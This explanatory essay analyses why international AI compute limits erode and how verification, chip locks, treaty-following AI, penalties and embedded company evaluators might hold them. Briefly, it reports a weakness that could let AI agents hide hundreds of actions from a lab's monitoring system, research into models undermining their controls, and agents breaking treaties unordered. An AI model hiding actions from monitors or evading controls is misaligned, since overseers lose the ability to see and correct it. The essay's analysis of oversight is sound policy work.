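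No country has broken any rule in this example, and inspectors would have reported full compliance throughout. The example also differs from Fearon's model because the stronger side gains leverage as time passes, before anyone has conceded anything. The parties would do better to settle the hardest questions early, including how to divide future increases, while everyone still has a lot to lose by leaving.

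### What inspectors learn

The monitoring cost in Gan's model covers only resources. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, describes a more basic difficulty. As Gan summarises it, the transparency that assures each side of the other's compliance can also threaten security. An inspector who visits a military data centre to measure its training runs may also learn where the most valuable equipment is, how well the owner protects it and what the armed forces use it for. A rival could use this information in a cyberattack or an airstrike.

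This objection can be added to Gan's example by assuming that information leaked through inspections reduces each country's gain from cooperating by a fifth. The most each country will pay for monitoring then falls by a fifth, the critical window rises to about 8.6 months, and the pause can hold only until about month 12. A larger loss would rule out the pause from the start.

The party that reveals more may also be in a weaker position in the next round of talks. If a country's inspectors have seen that its rival is far behind, it can press its demands with more confidence. But secrecy lets a weak country exaggerate its strength, and two sides that both overestimate their chances in a race are less likely to keep an agreement. So more transparency could strengthen or weaken a limit, depending on what it reveals.

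### Rules built into chips

One response is to automate the checking. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, the last of three reports commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, describe "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees". Each AI chip would have a small security processor inside a tamper-resistant case. The processor could certify, without revealing the model or the data, that a training run had stayed below a certain size, for example. A stricter version would block forbidden computations.

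Rival states would have to trust that nobody had sabotaged the processors. Aarne and Petrie suggest several checks, including close examination of one finished device in every thousand. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, there would be a 63% chance that the sample included at least one. Aarne and Petrie also expect inspectors and intelligence agencies to keep looking for tampered chips and hidden data centres, so the hardware would reduce intrusive inspection but not end it.

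The stricter version depends on mutually held keys. In its simplest form, it would work like this:

1. During assembly, the manufacturer stores a public key for each approving state in the processor.
2. New rules arrive as a software update, which the processor installs only if every approving state has signed it with its matching private key.
3. Each update expires after a set time, such as three months. If the owner hasn't installed another by then, the chip locks.
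4. If the states can't agree on new rules, a majority of them can sign an extension of the old ones.

Chip locks that enforce the compute cap come closer than any inspection scheme to restraining open demands for a higher one. A government that fails to get a higher cap can't obtain it by withdrawing, because the locks will still enforce the old one. It would first have to defeat the locks or build new chips without them, and the other states would have time to respond.

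But the keys also give each holder leverage. If extensions needed every signature, one state could threaten to let everybody's chips lock unless it got its way. Aarne and Petrie warn that approvers could "extract excessive concessions" like this, particularly a state that had secretly found a way around the locks on its own chips. Letting any one state extend the old rules removes the threat, but after everyone had agreed on a stricter update, a state could secretly extend the looser rules and keep using them. Requiring a majority is a compromise, though if only three states hold keys, any two can pressure the third.

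As with treaty expiry dates, what happens without a new agreement matters a great deal. If the chips lock by default, the party that can best survive a shutdown has the most leverage.

### Why the thresholds would still move

Aarne and Petrie nevertheless expect governments to renegotiate some limits continuously. The keys control the rules on chips that contain the processor, but not which chips must contain one or how many chips without one an owner may connect. A country that can make its own chips could stop fitting the processor to a certain class of them, and the signature requirement would not prevent this.

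Governments would also have good reasons to revisit these thresholds. If clusters of ordinary chips proved more dangerous than expected, governments should tighten the rules for them. If oversight worked well, they could allow larger clusters. They would consider these justified revisions in the same meetings where a chip-making country could try to loosen the terms.

Aarne and Petrie also discuss a "ratchet" under which rules could only become more permissive. It would protect chip owners from abusive new restrictions, and might suit an agreement that began with a very strict ban after an accident. But it would make erosion much worse, because the parties could never reverse a mistaken concession.

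Their own stability calculation again concerns a party that cheats first. Suppose winning an AI race is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement, losing is worth nothing, and a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the first to cheat has at least a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, the required chance falls to 56%. Like Gan's payoffs, these numbers are illustrative.

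They conclude that an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable than one with rules locked into the chips. Under verification alone, a country that detects cheating can lift its own restrictions immediately. With locked chips, if one side defeats the locks, its rivals remain bound until they can do the same. So although the locks best restrain a country that openly demands looser limits, they could make a successful secret breach much worse.

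### AI systems that follow a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that a government's AI agents be built to follow its instructions except where those would violate a designated treaty. Without this constraint, an agent loyal to its government but indifferent to the law might break a treaty without an explicit order, and other governments would have trouble telling whether anyone had ordered it to.

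Treaty-following AI could reduce the need for inspectors if other states can confirm which agents a government actually uses. It does less to guard against renegotiation, because the agents follow the treaty as it currently stands. If a stronger party obtains an amendment that doubles a compute cap, agents working as intended will follow the new cap. They would also be a poor tool for deciding whether the amendment was wise.

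### Linking the limit to other benefits

An agreement lasts longer if its members get something from it that they would lose by leaving. Suppose the pause in Gan's example also opened up trade worth an extra 0.1 to each country, about 4% of the value of cooperating. If a country lost this trade as soon as it cheated, the pause could hold until about month 25 instead of month 18.9. If a cheater kept the trade unless it was caught, the pause could hold until about month 22.

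Both members have to want to stay in the agreement, so the benefit has to come from the agreement itself. A payment from one member to the other makes the pause more valuable to the recipient but less valuable to the payer.

Who provides the benefit also matters. Proposals for AI agreements often have the leading state share its technology or profits with countries that accept limits. *Treaty-Following AI* notes that the leader could go back on this promise as its advantage grew. Worse, a country that had come to depend on the leader's models would be less able to refuse its next demand. The arrangement would then constrain only the weaker party, as in the hold-up problem.

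As a partial solution, Aarne and Petrie suggest that the leader could place copies of its models on other members' protected chips. Members could use these models privately but not copy them, and the leader could not take them back, even if it left. The leader could still refuse to share its next model, so the protection would weaken as the shared models went out of date.

### Automatic penalties

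A threat to punish a violator works only if the others will carry it out. In Gan's main example, a country that discovers a secret advance gains 1.2 by restarting its own programme and loses 0.8 in extra costs and risk, so the threat is believable. In the more dangerous version, the threat isn't believable for the first six months, so a victim of cheating might protest without retaliating during that time.

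An automatic penalty takes effect without a new decision. The UN snapback of sanctions on Iran worked this way, though it could be used only once and only at full strength. Members could equip protected chips with operating licences that need regular renewal. If a country exceeded the cap, part of its licences would lapse, and more would lapse if it continued. Small penalties for small breaches would make salami tactics harder, because no government would have to decide whether one slightly oversized training run was worth a crisis.

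Gan assumes that every finding is true, but real inspectors may misread a power bill or a satellite image. A mistaken penalty could do serious damage, such as cutting off a hospital's computing service. A short delay for an appeal would help, as long as it was much shorter than the response window.

Automatic penalties don't apply to a country that merely asks for a higher cap, and they shouldn't, because punishing requests would discourage members from presenting evidence that a limit had become too strict. Penalties have to apply to what a country does after its request is refused. Withdrawal clauses that require a departing member to give up its chips are meant to do this, but they work only if someone can enforce them.

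### Coalitions of weaker parties

A small country rarely has much leverage over a large one by itself, but several small countries together may control something the large one needs. Aarne and Petrie would give a bloc of smaller states one of the keys, so that no update could pass without the bloc's signature. They also note that no single country has the whole supply chain for leading AI chips. Countries that make essential parts could refuse to supply a government that abandoned the rules, which would leave that government worse off without an agreement.

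*Treaty-Following AI* mentions another source of leverage. Countries without leading AI developers, sometimes called middle powers, could open their markets only to AI agents that meet certain standards. A developer that expects much of its revenue from those markets would then lose money if it helped its government loosen a limit.

Such a coalition is hard to keep together. Voting inside the bloc raises the same problems as voting on a treaty council, and a strong country could win over individual members with cheap chips or a trade deal. The AI companies that dealt with the Pentagon never formed a coalition, which made Anthropic's refusal much less effective.

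### Evaluators inside AI companies

No treaty inspectors check the safety thresholds that companies set for themselves, but since September 2026 leading developers have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. If evaluators could examine the evidence before a company changed a threshold, outsiders could much more easily tell a justified revision from an unjustified loosening.

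In September, Dario Amodei called for AI companies to give such teams "employee-like access", according to Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. The White House accord later that month also promised an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

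CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that in an earlier trial, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring system. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its live safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

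OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. Companies have good reason to protect trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, but the right to remove information could also let them hide evidence that a threshold should be stricter.

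#### Who pays

Anthropic's first embedded evaluators came from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. CNBC (2026) reported that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, though it thinks governments or a common fund should eventually pay. Accenture also has an agreement with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, according to NPR. An unfavourable report could therefore put that agreement at risk as well as the evaluation fee.

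METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, apart from free use of models and computing power. It acknowledges that these benefits, and its work with unreleased models, give it a reason to stay on friendly terms with the companies. METR announced in August that donors had committed about $71 million over six months, so it should be able to survive without any one company's money. But only the company that owns an unreleased model, such as OpenAI, can let METR examine it.

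#### Who grants access

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four organisations can see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the task.

The best-known terms are Apollo Research's. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI, investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo may publicly describe the limits on its work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. If Apollo learns something from an OpenAI employee, it needs independent proof or OpenAI's formal confirmation before publishing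 it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo can say so.

These terms are better than those of the summer trial, but they give assessors less access than an employee has. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that the assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

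Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI may be starting small because nobody has settled how to protect its secrets. Still, a promise of employee-like access became a set of approved conversations within about two months, and the evaluators had no way to hold OpenAI to the original promise.

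Employees may also hesitate to talk. In October CNBC reported that OpenAI had fired three staff members who, the company said, had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were actually fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

#### What evaluators can do about an unfavourable result

Evaluators rely on AI companies for both access and time to test their models. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether models could help with biological weapons, agreed to examine OpenAI's Astra in five business days but got four, NPR reported. A voluntary standard for evaluators says at least 20 are often necessary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator can refuse poor terms, but the company may then hire a less demanding one.

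The tasks OpenAI has announced for its four assessors mostly concern the behaviour of its models and the systems that monitor them. None is to decide whether a change to OpenAI's safety framework is justified. The assessors' reports could still be useful evidence if OpenAI later wanted to loosen a threshold, especially if they appeared before it asked to.

Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht that evaluators can't change companies' behaviour without other tools, such as a requirement that companies fix the problems evaluators find. Governments are beginning to provide some of these tools. In September California adopted two laws, one creating a framework for independent organisations that verify AI safety and the other creating a register of AI auditors. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would have the federal government license such verification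 organisations, and OpenAI supports it. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control.

A licence could help evaluators refuse bad terms, particularly if the law also guaranteed them access and money from a common fund. Without those guarantees, a licensed evaluator would still need the goodwill of the company it evaluates to get its next assignment.
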